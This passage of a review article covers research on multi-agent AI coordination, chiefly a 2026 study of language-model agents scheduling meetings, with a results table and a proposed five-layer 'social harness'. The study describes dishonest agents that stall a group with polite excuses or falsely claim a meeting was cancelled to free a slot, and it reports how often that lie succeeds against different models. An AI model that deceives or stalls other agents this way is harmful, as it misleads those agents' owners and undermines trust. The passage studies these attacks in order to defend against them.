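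Researchers would then use many different tests to measure how strongly an agent has a property, and study how that property affects what happens when agents meet. In GovSim, for example, agents managed shared resources better when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Tilli would reserve simulated games for checking predictions of this kind. Some of the listed properties, such as skill at persuasion, could help or harm depending on the agent's other properties and how the agent is used.

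The list came out of a workshop at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat, which brought together people from universities and companies. It covers commitments, trust, norms and punishment, which multi-agent researchers had studied for decades. Tilli's references include two older papers from that research, both about programs that learn to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but none of the references covers the older work on norms or commitments. Singh's proposal to define a promise as a public obligation would have been useful here, because it lets an observer check whether an agent keeps its promises without knowing what the agent believes.

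### Agents that can't arrange a meeting

Rosenschein and Genesereth's examples in 1985 included automated secretaries that arrange a meeting for different owners. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, gave the same task to language-model agents. In one version, a professor's agent had to schedule a meeting with several teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its owner's calendar, and all were honest. Chugh and colleagues ran every setting ten times, either with GPT-5.4 for all the agents or with Claude Opus 4.8 for one of them, usually the professor's.

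The table gives the results for five assistants.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-5.4 only: success | Messages | With Claude: success | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, separate memory for each conversation | 30% | 242 | 0% | 126 |
| Private messages, one memory for all conversations | 50% | 237 | 90% | 204 |
| Group messages, delivered to all in the same order | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

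With separate memories, the professor's agent couldn't combine the replies, and it sometimes gave different assistants different times. Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots had a similar problem in the 1990s, and STEAM solved it by requiring every member to confirm before any could start. Group messages greatly reduced traffic, but agents still talked over each other because they began replying before seeing the latest message.

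Even when only one student wanted to meet the professor, the GPT-5.4 agents with separate memories exchanged an average of 162 messages. After booking the meeting, they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks. They had no rule for when to stop confirming, which a protocol needs.

A dishonest agent could do further damage. One stalled the group by politely making excuses, which worked because nobody had said how many people had to attend. Another claimed that a meeting on its target's calendar had been cancelled, so that the target would free the slot. This lie succeeded every time when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and less often when one used Claude. Chugh and colleagues had refined the attack against GPT-5.4, so the comparison may make Claude look more resistant than it is.

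They cite a 1994 paper in which Eithan Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein designed a meeting scheduler that users could not manipulate, but only for the task, and they don't test its method. The method would be a natural comparison, although a rule that makes users report their preferences honestly would not by itself stop an agent from lying about a cancelled meeting.

Their own proposal is a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers:

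1. Agents sign their messages, so that nobody can impersonate another agent or its owner.
2. The network delivers group messages reliably and decides who speaks next before an agent starts to write.
3. Each agent has a personal firewall, which checks whether a sender has the authority to make a claim or request.
4. The agents share norms for the task, such as how many people must attend and when to stop talking.
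5. Institutions keep records that nobody can secretly alter, investigate complaints and punish offenders.

The fourth layer revives the idea of social laws, for which Chugh and colleagues cite Shoham and Tennenholtz. The third and fifth layers address what happens when a rogue agent ignores the law, a question Shoham and Tennenholtz had raised but not answered. For important tasks, the norms would be a precise protocol that a designer could check in advance for dead ends.

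Chugh and colleagues also explain why they can't adopt the classical methods unchanged. Traditional protocols for unreliable networks assume that every honest participant follows exact instructions, but language-model agents interpret ambiguous sentences. Those protocols aim for agreement on any single result, while the agents' owners care which result they get. Checking a message's form also won't expose a false statement that looks valid. Chugh and colleagues reject KQML's definitions because nobody can inspect a language model's beliefs and intentions, which is close to the objection Singh made in the 1990s.

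Apart from the group messages, they have not tested whether these layers prevent the failures they found. The checks would slow the agents down, since only one could speak at a time and a model would have to examine each incoming message. All the agents, or at least those worth dealing with, would also have to adopt the harness before they met. Protocols designed in advance depend on somebody knowing which agents will interact and giving them common rules. But in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had coordinated without anyone designing them to.
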